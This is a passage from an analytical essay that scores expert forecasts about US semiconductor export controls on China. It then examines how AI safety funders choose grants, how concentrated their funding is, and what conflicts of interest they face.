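In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a CSET paper, Khan (2021) advised the United States and its allies to exploit this position in two steps. They would first deny China the tools, materials and software for advanced chip factories, so that it had to keep importing advanced chips. They could then deny those chips to the military and other dangerous users while broadly permitting sales for peaceful commercial use. Khan and a colleague, Carrick Flynn, had urged much the same a few months earlier, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should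 Limit China's Access to Semiconductor Equipment Through Stricter Export Controls* (2020). Khan also warned that broad controls without allies could damage the American chip industry.

The government took only part of this advice. That October, Gregory Allen explained why in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. In 2015 the United States had barred Intel from selling high-end chips to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies. So the Biden administration banned sales of the most powerful AI chips to every buyer in China, including commercial ones. It also restricted design software, chipmaking tools and the parts used to build those tools, all before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join. Allen called the policy astutely targeted. CSET's original plan, like Alstott's plan for testing AI models, was never fully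 tried.

### What each side predicted

Khan made the clearest forecast, estimating for CSET in January 2021 that China would not develop commercial EUV machines for at least a decade and might never do so, though he allowed for a surprise. He also speculated that without foreign tools China might be unable to keep even its existing 14 nm factories running. In late 2022, the ChinaTalk newsletter article *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations* predicted that making 7 nm chips at scale without American technology would be impossible for "perhaps a decade or more".

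Other supporters were confident but less precise. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, expected the government to "largely achieve its stated objectives". Rasser directed the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Wolf was a fellow at CSET and a partner in a law firm, and had helped run US export controls until 2017. "Largely" is too vague to score, but they also made a prediction that can be checked. They thought China was unlikely to retaliate by curbing exports of rare earths, the metals used in many electronic products, because that would be too great an escalation. Emily Weinstein, also of CSET, was more cautious in NBR's *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC* (2022). She expected the controls to delay Chinese AI and raise its costs rather than halt it, and said that they could become counterproductive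 over time if allies did not join.

William Reinsch had helped create the older policy of selling China slightly outdated technology, and had mixed feelings about ending it. In CSIS's *Export Controls*, written about two months after the rules appeared, he put the lost sales at $4–6 billion, mostly in chipmaking equipment. Asked whether China would speed up its own development, he answered "yes, certainly". He thought the controls would achieve their aim in the short run but could weaken the United States in the long run. The following June, East Asia Forum's *US chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* (2023) also predicted faster Chinese development. It predicted that losses would be small at first for chip companies and large for toolmakers, and that both would grow as the rules covered more products. Experts quoted by BusinessLIVE (2022) within a week of the announcement thought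 Chinese chipmakers would try to make advanced chips with older tools that the rules didn't cover.

These forecasts are hard to score too. Reinsch didn't say over what period American companies would lose the $4–6 billion, and "faster" can't be checked without a baseline. The official aims were no clearer. The Commerce Department said it wanted to limit China's advanced weapons and its human rights abuses, but outsiders have little data on the weapons. A few weeks earlier, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, then national security adviser Jake Sullivan had said the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI, a goal that almost any lead could satisfy.

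### Four years of changes

| When | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Under American pressure, the Netherlands blocks the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker |
| October 2022 | The United States bans sales of the best AI chips and many chipmaking tools to China |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict their own tools; in October the United States extends its ban to slightly weaker chips |
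| December 2024–January 2025 | Further tightening, and a "diffusion rule" that would limit AI chip sales to most countries |
| April–August 2025 | President Trump's administration repeals the diffusion rule. It also bans the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls, then allows it again, but China tells its companies not to buy it |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell China the more powerful H200, with 25% of the price going to the government |
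| August 2026 | The first H200s reach the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent |
| November 2026 | Nvidia says it will stop selling the H200 in China |

The United States tightened the chip ban in 2023 because the first version was easy to get around. That version covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its processing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Within weeks Nvidia announced the A800, which had about the same processing speed as its banned predecessor but exchanged data more slowly. The Commerce Department later concluded that such chips were "nearly comparable" for training AI models. Rasser and Wolf had named the A800 as something to watch, but Reinsch had reported that most close observers thought the rules were relatively airtight.

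China's refusal to buy surprised people who assumed that it would take any chip it could get. Chinese companies had bought no H200s by mid-May 2026, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). In July an American official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that the United States had licensed ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to about 100,000 each, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia's announcement in November came a day after new American export rules.

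The Brookings commentary attributes the refusal partly to the H20 affair, from which Chinese officials learned that Washington might withdraw any chip that proved useful. They also wanted customers for China's own chip industry. The refusal is a problem for Khan's plan, which relied on China importing chips it couldn't make well. But Khan proposed steady sales to civilian buyers, and Washington kept cutting off and restoring the supply, so his plan wasn't fairly tested.

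### Tools and factories

Khan's forecast about EUV machines has held up so far. A team in Shenzhen that includes former ASML engineers has reportedly built a prototype using parts from older ASML machines, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. But Khan had noted that going from a prototype to a commercial machine can take years, and his ten-year forecast runs until January 2031.

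The forecasts about factories did worse. Rasser and Wolf wrote that a main goal was to freeze Chinese production of logic chips, the kind that do calculations, at roughly the 14 nm level. Eleven months after the rules, Huawei announced a phone with a 7 nm processor, which SMIC had made without EUV machines, much as the experts in BusinessLIVE had expected. According to the CSIS article, the controls have since largely kept China from going beyond 7 nm. ChinaTalk's forecast looks poor, but its condition was never met, because the rules still let some foreign tools and materials reach the factories that make Huawei's AI chips.

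Critics have better evidence on Chinese-made tools. In 2023 Chinese companies supplied about 10% to 15% of the chipmaking equipment bought in China, depending on the estimate. By 2025 their share had reached 35%. In the CSIS article, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell attribute much of this growth to the controls, which they say made Chinese factories that had preferred foreign tools fear losing access to them.

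How far that vindicates the critics depends on what would have happened otherwise. The controls added 20 percentage points if the share would have stayed at 15% without them, but only five if China's subsidies would have raised it to 30% anyway. In CSIS's late-2024 study *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Allen argues that it is wrong to assume controls always speed up self-sufficiency. He notes that China set targets for replacing foreign tools in 2015, that its toolmakers' research spending was already growing very fast before 2022, and that China came to dominate solar cells without any American controls. He also reports that the memory-chip maker YMTC had over 800 people, including suppliers' staff, working to replace American technology from 2019, when no significant controls applied to it, which suggests that fear of controls can have some of the same effect as controls.

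Shivakumar and his co-authors write that China beat its official target of 30% for domestic tools. But Allen's study lists that target as one for equipment at 20–14 nm, and Shivakumar and his co-authors think the gains were probably in tools for older chips. Some Chinese claims were also far too optimistic. Noon (2024), in *How Washington Can Save its Semiconductor Controls on China*, reports that in April 2024 the head of a leading Chinese toolmaker said domestic machines could replace 80% of imported ones by the end of that year.

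The toolmakers' losses didn't arrive as Reinsch expected, and there was no sudden fall in revenue after 2022. For the three biggest American toolmakers, revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). Some of those sales may have come early, because Chinese factories were stockpiling machines before the next round of controls. Companies also told CSIS that their sales would have grown considerably more if Chinese customers hadn't been replacing American tools.

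### Chips made, bought and smuggled

Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, gives the most favourable account of the controls' effect on chip production in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). He thinks SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips if it had had EUV machines. Huawei would instead make only about 200,000 AI chips in 2025, according to testimony to Congress, while China had legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips in 2024.

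Huawei's biggest source was a shell company that had illegally obtained over 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a CSIS article by Shivakumar and his co-authors, explains that these were chiplets and that Huawei puts two in each of its newer processors. That is enough for about a million processors, or roughly five years' production at Huawei's 2025 rate. The article also describes three men accused of using false pretences to buy $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips, which ended up in Malaysia.

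Allen foresaw much of this. In October 2022 he warned that Chinese cloud companies could order extra chips for their data centres abroad and smuggle them home, and that the Commerce Department's export office lacked the money to stop them. Rasser and Wolf noticed that the rules also let Chinese companies legally rent computing power overseas. ByteDance and Alibaba have reportedly done so in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

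Domestic production has since grown. Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 of a chip that it compares to Nvidia's H20, and at least nine Chinese companies have each delivered or received orders for more than 10,000 chips. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese chips to take half of China's AI chip market in 2026. But that share doesn't show how many chips China has, because it rises if American chips disappear from the market, even if the total supply falls. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that Chinese companies need more chips, more electricity and bigger data centres to match American performance. The comparison with the H20 supports this, because Nvidia had deliberately weakened that chip and Trump called it obsolete in 2025.

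### Models

Advocates and critics agree more about Chinese models. Miller concluded in July 2025 that the controls had "not seriously slowed" improvements in their quality. In June 2026 the Brookings commentary put them months behind the best American models and attributed the gap to a shortage of computing power. The founder of DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model startled the industry in January 2025, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money. These accounts fit Weinstein's forecast of delay and extra cost fairly well. They fit Allen's forecast less well, because he thought China would fall further behind in computing as American chips improved, and by mid-2025 no widening gap had appeared in model quality.

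American officials offer another reason for China's progress. They have accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If distillation explains much of the progress, good Chinese models are weaker evidence that chips don't matter, because a company that learns from American models can follow them closely with less computing power but will find it harder to overtake them. But the officials have an interest in explaining the progress without blaming the chip controls.

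Running a model for millions of users also takes many chips, and the evidence on whether China has enough is mixed. DeepSeek restricted access to its service after its success in early 2025, presumably because it couldn't meet demand, and a Tencent executive said chip shortages could slow the use of AI. Yet media reports suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle. Miller suspects that state-owned companies bought chips for political reasons and ran their data centres badly. By 2026, some estimates put the price of using Chinese models at about a sixth of that of American ones. A severe shortage would normally push prices up, though Chinese companies may be selling at a loss or offering smaller models.

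### Sales at home and abroad

The controls look most successful outside China. Miller found only one announced deal to install Huawei's AI chips abroad. It was for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted it. That was in mid-2025, and foreign buyers could still turn to China as its production grows. None of the advocates' forecasts described above mentioned this market, so although the result supports the policy, it doesn't show that they foresaw it.

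American chip companies have lost far more in China than anyone predicted. In 2022 Allen cited an estimate that Nvidia had 95% of the country's AI chip sales. Nvidia earned $12–15 billion there in 2024 from the H20 alone, and the ban in April 2025 led it to write off $5.5 billion. By June 2026, according to the Brookings commentary, the American share was zero. East Asia Forum came closest when it warned that small losses for chip companies would grow. But it also warned that American firms would run short of money for research, and Nvidia hasn't.

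China has also retaliated. Critics now blame the controls for Chinese restrictions on rare earths, according to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, though the two countries were also fighting over tariffs. CSIS's 2022 column *Export Control* had said to watch for retaliation, on the grounds that China always retaliates in the end.

| Measure | Result | Whose forecasts did better |
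|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | One reported prototype, nothing commercial | Advocates, so far |
| Advanced factories | 7 nm by 2023, little beyond it | Critics |
| Chinese-made tools | From 10–15% of China's market in 2023 to 35% in 2025 | Critics, if the controls caused most of the rise |
| Chinese AI chips | Far fewer than Nvidia had sold there, but growing | Advocates until 2025, unclear since |
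| Smuggling | Large | Advocates, who had warned about it |
| Quality of Chinese models | Months behind | The cautious advocates, who expected delay |
| Running models at scale | Conflicting evidence | Neither |
| AI infrastructure abroad | Almost none from China by mid-2025 | Advocates gained, but hadn't forecast it |
| American sales in China | Tool sales rose until 2024; AI chip sales later collapsed | Critics on chips, not on tools |
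| Retaliation | Restrictions on rare earths | Critics |

### Five verdicts

The published assessments reach different conclusions mainly because they address different questions. Miller compares China with what it might have become with EUV machines, and concludes that the controls gave the United States a commanding lead in AI hardware. His comparison depends on a series of guesses, including that SMIC would have bought many of the machines and that the Chinese government would have paid for a huge expansion. The first guess is well founded, because SMIC had tried to buy an EUV machine.

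Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that controls alone will "largely fail" to slow China, because smugglers evade them and developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Its examples are DeepSeek and the Huawei phone. Both show that China kept advancing, but they don't show how fast it would have advanced with all the chips it wanted. Chatham House also accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. It recommends a different policy, which would add limits on cloud access and on the use of AI models.

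Shivakumar and his co-authors judge the controls by their effect on China's self-reliance and find that the controls have accelerated it. ITIF judges them by the health of American industry. In May, ITIF (2025) called cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Seven months later it published *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025), whose title makes American leadership in chips the goal. By that measure, Nvidia's lost sales are a failure even if withholding the chips slowed China down.

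Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) makes the most useful argument about how to choose between these measures. If AI that far exceeds human ability is close, a lead of even a few months could be worth a great deal of lost business. If it is distant, American companies are giving up the world's largest chip market for little. In February, the commentary argued for looser controls on the grounds that AI progress had hit a wall. Since then, progress has been faster than most forecasters predicted, and several now expect AI to replace the best human researchers within about a year. By the commentary's own reasoning, this strengthens the case for strict controls.

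### Does weak enforcement count?

Supporters can blame much of the disappointment on the government. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* quotes one supporter as saying that the United States could cut smuggling to negligible levels if it had the political will, for example by requiring chips to report their location. Chatham House argues, in effect, that demand for AI chips is so strong that someone will always find a way around the controls. Smuggling gives China chips that the controls were meant to deny it, but it is also evidence that Chinese factories can't supply enough, because people wouldn't otherwise take such risks.

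Allen deserves credit for warning about enforcement before it failed. But he supported the policy in the same paper, while explaining that the agency in charge wasn't ready for it. A government has to carry out advice with the staff and budget it has, so an adviser who recommends a policy is also recommending the enforcement it is likely to get. Smuggling is therefore evidence against the advice, even though Allen foresaw the enforcement problem. Rasser and Wolf said success depended on good implementation and allies' cooperation, but didn't say how likely either was. Allies did cooperate, at least on tools, but implementation was weaker.

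### Advisers marking their own work

Most of the people judging the controls had already taken a side. ITIF had opposed them for months before its second article. In 2025 Shivakumar and his co-authors called them "at best a short-term palliative", and their next article found evidence that the controls were backfiring. The Brookings commentary of June 2026 bases its claim that China can manage without Nvidia's chips on the analyst Paul Triolo, who has advocated lifting some of the controls and loosening others. Brookings discloses that Google is a donor.

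CNAS has the same difficulty from the other direction. In 2022 Rasser expected the controls to succeed, and in April CNAS (2026) urged the government to tighten those on chipmaking tools, overriding allies if necessary. It rejected the objection that this would push China towards self-sufficiency, arguing that Chinese engineers already learn from the foreign machines they buy. That may well be right, but if every success is taken as evidence that controls work and every failure as evidence that they should be stricter, no result can count against the original advice. Critics do the reverse when they treat each new Chinese chip as proof that the controls have backfired.

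Allen has been more candid than most, writing for CSIS in 2025 that the 2022 controls "did not achieve all of their intended goals". But he was assessing a policy he had supported, and his 2022 paper received money from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropy founded by a former head of Google. The data in his study of toolmakers are more useful than his verdict, because a critic can check them and draw a different conclusion.

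CSIS publishes Allen, Reinsch and Shivakumar, whose views on chip controls differ, so at least one of its authors will have been right whatever happens. CSIS says that it takes no policy positions and that its authors speak for themselves. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* records that Brookings published Khan and Flynn's case for controls in 2020. In 2026, Brookings published the piece lamenting that American chip companies had lost the Chinese market. An official who wants to learn from these records will therefore have to assess each author separately.

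## What can funding, procedures and openness tell us when results cannot?

Few advisers have made forecasts as checkable as Khan's, and an official often has to act before even those can be checked. She can still look at how an adviser works: who pays for the advice, what the adviser would lose by being wrong, whether it publishes its reasoning and its mistakes, and whether outsiders check its work. Goldman's list of evidence covers some of this under interests and other experts' appraisals. These signs are easier to find than results, but they help only if advisers who show them also tend to judge well, which is hard to establish without results.

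Jason Green-Lowe tried to judge AI safety funders this way in seven online essays in 2025. He had a stake in the question because he led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws and shut down that year after losing its funding. His wider complaint was that funders pay for too much research and too little lobbying of the kind CAIP did.

### Grants without feedback

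Green-Lowe compares AI governance with malaria prevention. A funder that pays for bed nets can see how malaria rates change where people use them. Over the years it learns which grants worked and, from that, which ways of choosing grants work, so even an inexperienced team can improve.

He argues that governance funders can't learn like this, because AI either causes a catastrophe or it doesn't, and by the time anyone knows, it will be too late to choose different grants. Funders also often can't explain how a grant is supposed to help. They can count the citations of a paper they funded, but citations show that other researchers noticed it, not that an official did anything differently.

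A reader objected that one can track an advocacy campaign's progress in much finer detail. Green-Lowe agreed that this was possible but said it would take deliberate effort. He suggested counting meetings with politicians, favourable press mentions, endorsements that congressional offices quote, and edits to bills, weighted by importance.

*The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, an account by a former employee, gives figures of this kind for CAIP: 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years and three draft bills that CAIP's edits improved. But the former employee's most straightforward answer to whether the work made a difference is that nobody really knows. The figures show that CAIP could get congressional staff to listen, but a group with bad ideas could have produced the same figures.

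In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post, however, staff at Coefficient Giving say they have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, have learned from watching what those grants achieved, and have private information that only a funder gets. They are probably right about short-term results. A funder can see whether a grantee hired well, collapsed or persuaded a senator, and Open Philanthropy's scored forecasts were mostly about events like these. But a funder can't yet see whether the senator's bill made AI safer, and outsiders can't check what the funder has learned in private.

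### Who chooses the grants?

Green-Lowe also read the public biographies of people who handle AI safety grants at five funders to see how many had political experience. The funders were Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). To count as a full expert, someone needed several years in politics or government, including a job that involved persuading people to adopt a political position. Research at a think tank didn't qualify.

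He found one clear expert and 15 people whose background was mainly in research. Five more cases were borderline, some of them posts that Longview was still filling, and he counted each as half an expert and half a researcher. Another ten people had about a year of political experience, which he counted as 15% of an expert each, and three of those ten also counted as half a researcher:

experts = 1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5

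researchers = 15 + (5 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.5) = 19

That makes almost four researchers for every political expert. The ratio would be about two to one if all five borderline cases were really experts, and nearly nine to one if all five were really researchers.

Green-Lowe estimates that the wider field of American AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate, and he suspects that grantmakers fund researchers because they understand and like that kind of work. He may be right, but a funder with good reasons to think research more useful would also hire researchers and pay for research, so we can't tell from this ratio whether funders are biased or have a considered view. Green-Lowe accepts that funders ask political insiders for advice, but he thinks many of these insiders are too junior and that nothing obliges a funder to explain why it ignored them.

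He also found nobody on the AI safety teams who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Longview employed someone who had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade, but not on its AI team. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, is less worried about experience. Writing online as lukeprog, he says that general grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university, and that four such recruits moved "tons of money" and helped shape strategy in their first 18 months. That shows the funder trusted them, but not that the money went to the right places.

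### The case for written criteria

Before CAIP, Green-Lowe spent five years refereeing grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western United States. Applicants could see in advance how they would earn points. For example, a housing programme could get up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Where a criterion called for judgement, a panel of independent judges scored each part and the organisers averaged the results. The organisers also published the scores.

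Green-Lowe thinks AI safety funders should do something similar, mainly because people who choose grants by feel may favour what is familiar without noticing. A grantmaker with a written scale can still inflate a favourite's score, but she has to say something she knows is false, which most people at charities dislike doing. Applicants would also know what to aim for. Green-Lowe says he might have turned down the work if CAIP had known in 2023 what its donors expected, which would have saved those donors about $2 million. Critics can also challenge criteria that they can read, as Green-Lowe does with those of a disability foundation that gives five times as many points for having disabled people in leadership as for showing that a project is needed.

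Green-Lowe would let funders overrule a score as long as they wrote down why. He calculates that Open Philanthropy could pay for all this with about half a per cent of what it gave to AI governance.

Open Philanthropy published the main things it considered, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgement, awareness of risks and cost-effectiveness, but said it weighed them "holistically". In its rejection letter to CAIP, it praised the group's policy thinking, doubted its "political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record too weak, but gave no scores. Longview says it gives donors numerical predictions of the results when it recommends a grant, but Green-Lowe couldn't find out whether it makes any for the applicants it rejects. LTFF's fund managers score each application from −5 to +5. An application needs an average above a threshold, most recently 2.9, but the fund doesn't say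 what earns a point. One of its managers told Green-Lowe that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria, and Green-Lowe responded with examples of foundations that do.

Another grantmaker objected that if funders rewarded meetings with Congress, applicants would book hundreds of useless ones to earn points. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people are rewarded for improving it. Green-Lowe replied that a funder can also score the quality of the meetings, and that a restaurant can't easily pass a hygiene inspection without cleaning its kitchen.

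The restaurant comparison works because we know that clean kitchens prevent food poisoning. Similarly, providing a bed for the night is most of a homeless shelter's purpose. But nobody has shown that meetings with Congress lead to better AI laws, and if Green-Lowe is right that governance funders get almost no feedback, they can't know which achievements deserve points. A written scale would make their decisions more consistent and easier to criticise, but not necessarily correct. If a funder scored every applicant, including those it rejected, someone could eventually compare the scores with what the groups went on to do, which might be the scale's greatest value.

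One LTFF manager suggested measuring all projects by how many "micro-dooms" they avert, where a micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100. The manager later decided that such estimates were too hard to make accurately and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. Green-Lowe answered that grantmakers who can't estimate a project's value even to the nearest factor of ten don't know enough to pick individual projects, and should fund every plausible one in the most effective category. He thinks that category is advocacy, but choosing it requires the same kind of estimate.

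### Replies from funders and readers

Green-Lowe sent drafts of his last two essays to all five funders a week before publishing them. Several people corrected facts, but he says none of the corrections affected his main points. One grantmaker warned that complaining in public would make it harder to recruit the politically experienced staff he wanted funders to hire.

A reader gave the best defence of the funders, arguing that when all the major ones have turned down a well-known group, there is usually a reason. Funders rarely publish it because that would embarrass the group or expose whoever told them. An outsider can't see whether CAIP had offended congressional staff or was getting in the way of better organisations. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted criticism of that kind, but that nobody had offered him any.

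This is good advice for deciding whether to give CAIP $1,000. It is less helpful for judging the funders, because it relies on their private reasons being sound. Several refusals are stronger evidence than one only if the funders decided independently. One of the people who recommend grants for SFF told CAIP that they had mainly deferred to people in Washington. If other funders asked the same people, the refusals may have repeated a single opinion.

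CAIP's former employee at first blamed its failure to find funding on a general dislike of advocacy, but after talking to people who knew the funders, came to think CAIP's own failings mattered more. It had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and two founding members left early. Other advocacy groups did find money. The former employee also estimates that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to direct lobbying, but gives a range of 1% to 15%, which is too wide to show how neglected lobbying is.

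So CAIP's closure is poor evidence that the funders chose badly, but better evidence that they explain their decisions badly. If these were their reasons, they could have explained them to Green-Lowe in a page.

Another reader thought staffing explained much of the informality, because few qualified people want to make grants full-time, and assessing a part-timer's judgement takes as long as assessing a full-timer's, even though the part-timer does perhaps a quarter of the work. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, a former member of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team also describes a shortage of grantmakers and calls the work largely invisible.

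### Where the money comes from

A few funders provide most of the money for AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives these figures, many of them estimates, for technical and policy work together:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
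| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |

With the smaller funders included, Coefficient Giving provided roughly 70% of the 2025 total, though the bulletin's figure for Coefficient Giving is somewhat higher than the funder's own. If the forecasts are right, its share will fall to about 56% in 2026. Most of its money still comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving says that other donors supplied over $200 million of the just over $1 billion for all its causes in 2025, more than twice as much as they gave the year before. About four-fifths therefore came from Good Ventures. Moskovitz is also among the first donors to a new fund, Lightcone Commons,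 so an applicant rejected by one funder may find that he also helps fund the next.

Open Philanthropy has given large sums to RAND and CSET, and has also funded GovAI. An official who hears the same advice from all three is hearing from organisations that one funder chose to support.

Critics object to this influence. Michele Loi, Müller and Spielkamp point to reporting by Politico and work by the European AI & Society Fund, itself a funder, on the spread of effective altruist ideas, staff and money through politics and philanthropy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, often by calculation, how to do the most good, and Open Philanthropy grew out of it. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp think the movement's emphasis on extinction suits AI companies. In their view, a distant catastrophe doesn't threaten this year's profits, so a company can look responsible by funding safety research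 and avoid answering for the harm it does now.

That describes some company behaviour well, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent the catastrophes this movement worries about. Muehlhauser has also published examples of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees criticising the leading AI companies. A colleague had gathered the examples unsystematically. After a reader noticed that one of the journalists on the list had no known grant, Muehlhauser checked and withdrew two names.

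### Bought views or shared views?

A funder's grantees may agree with it because it pays them, or it may have chosen them because they already agreed. Company-sponsored drug studies raise the same question. Muehlhauser's case fits the second explanation. In *lukeprog's quick takes* he says he has believed since 2010 that superintelligence, if anyone built it under conditions like today's, would probably kill or disempower everyone. Open Philanthropy didn't start funding AI safety until 2015.

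Readers can test this for other advisers by looking up what they wrote before they had the grant. Another test is whether grantees can criticise the funder and keep their money. That is harder than criticising AI companies when the funder is worried about those companies too. One critic who debated Muehlhauser conceded that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who attacked it, but guessed that a group could well lose a grant for attacking Good Ventures or Moskovitz. The critic gave no example.

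Donors' preferences have limited some grants. Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser said the limits were fuzzy, that other donors had paid for such work, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Good Ventures later agreed to consider a wider range of proposals, case by case. The critic also worried that, because disagreeing repeatedly with a main donor is uncomfortable, Open Philanthropy's estimates of what a grant would achieve might be least reliable where Good Ventures had strong feelings. This is a plausible worry about any adviser with one large client, such as a think tank that depends on one company.

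Which explanation is right matters little to an official who is counting opinions. Suppose 40 out of 100 qualified analysts favour licensing AI developers, and a funder that also favours it supports ten of the 40. All ten are sincere, and none has changed their mind for money. But when all ten recommend licensing, the official learns what the funder favours and still doesn't know that 60 equally qualified analysts disagree. A shared funder is a reason to give less weight to the number of groups that agree, but not to ignore their arguments, which she can still have somebody check.

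### Industry money and personal stakes

The same applies to groups that take money from technology companies. Google's donations to Brookings don't show that Brookings is wrong about chip exports, but she should not treat Brookings and a Google lobbyist as two independent voices on a rule that would affect Google. Companies can also influence policy without think tanks. They hire former congressional staff as lobbyists, and they can donate to PACs, committees that raise money for election campaigns. Scott Alexander's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* returns to an old puzzle about why industries with so much at stake had spent so little on elections. Spending on the 2018 American elections totalled $5 billion, while Americans spent $12 billion on almonds that year.

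Safety money is also becoming harder to distinguish from industry money. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and if it gives the expected $250 million, it will be the third-largest AI safety funder in 2026. A group that takes this money and then advises a government on rules for OpenAI has a conflict of interest, whatever it recommends. The foundation's two staff would also have little time to examine each proposal, since they would have to give away $125 million each, compared with about $14 million each at Coefficient Giving.

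Funders that worry about AI can also profit from it. Macroscopic Ventures invests for profit in its areas of interest, and Berger expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new giving, some of which Coefficient Giving hopes to direct. These interests would tend to make a funder more lenient towards the industry, so they are no reason to discount its grantees' calls for strict rules. Funders' reputations may bias them in the opposite direction, because people who have spent ten years warning about AI would find it awkward to conclude that it was safe.

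Some advisers have given up a lot of money for their work. Berger says that people he tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies. One donor, discussing Green-Lowe's essays, was reassured when charity staff could clearly earn more elsewhere, because the donor thought such staff were less likely to mislead donors. But the donor said this counted for only about 2% of a decision. That low weight seems right, because a pay cut is good evidence that someone is sincere, but sincere people can still be badly wrong.

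A better incentive would reward accuracy whatever the conclusion. The critic of Good Ventures offered to bet that Good Ventures had made over 90% of the grants Open Philanthropy influenced in 2024. The offer included a third party to settle the result, which was necessary because the answer depends on how much credit Open Philanthropy deserves for money that other donors gave. Muehlhauser answered with one counterexample and said he would rather not spend more time on the argument. Such offers are rare, and few policy advisers lose anything when a recommendation turns out badly.

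### Recording mistakes

*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by the fund's former chair, describes ways in which the fund fell short. People who read a draft thought it sounded too negative, so the chair added that the fund had probably done a lot of good overall. The essay also reports that the fund supported 34 of 211 applications (16%) in 2020 and 263 of 878 (30%) in the year to March 2023. Publishing these figures lets outsiders ask whether the applications improved or the managers had less time to be selective.

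An official can learn something from an organisation's list of its own mistakes, even though the organisation chose what to include. The list shows that somebody looked for errors and could describe them without losing their job. An organisation that admits to ten mistakes may well be more reliable than one that admits to none, so judging by the number would penalise honest organisations. The official can learn more from whether the mistakes were important and whether anything changed afterwards. Open Philanthropy, for example, publicly scored hundreds of small forecasts but apparently never published its promised review of its grant to OpenAI.

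Funders can also become less open. According to the bulletin, LTFF hasn't published a report on its grants for a long time. In March 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism was advertising for a person to lead the fund, publish the reasoning behind its grants and give applicants feedback. Manifund, a smaller funder that gave $6 million in 2025, runs a platform where everything is public. That makes its choices easy to inspect, although a larger funder that deals with confidential government work could hardly make everything public.

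Outside reviewers can find errors that an organisation has missed or would rather not mention. They can check a calculation or a quotation, and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. But they are no better than the original adviser at predicting whether a law will work, and a reviewer who hopes for a grant from the same funder may soften their criticism. Green-Lowe suggests that donors who doubt the big funders should pay for their own review. He estimates that an experienced analyst could write criteria and run one round of grants in three months for about $50,000. A government department that is about to rely on a think tank's report could hire such a person for a few weeks for less.

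### Reputation

An official without the time for any of this may turn to the best-known think tank. For years she could look up its rank in the Global Go To Think Tank Index, which James McGann of the University of Pennsylvania and the magazine Foreign Policy first released in January 2009. The seventh edition, the Think Tanks and Civil Societies Program's *2013 Global Go To Think Tank Index*, ranked organisations worldwide, by region, by subject and for special achievements.

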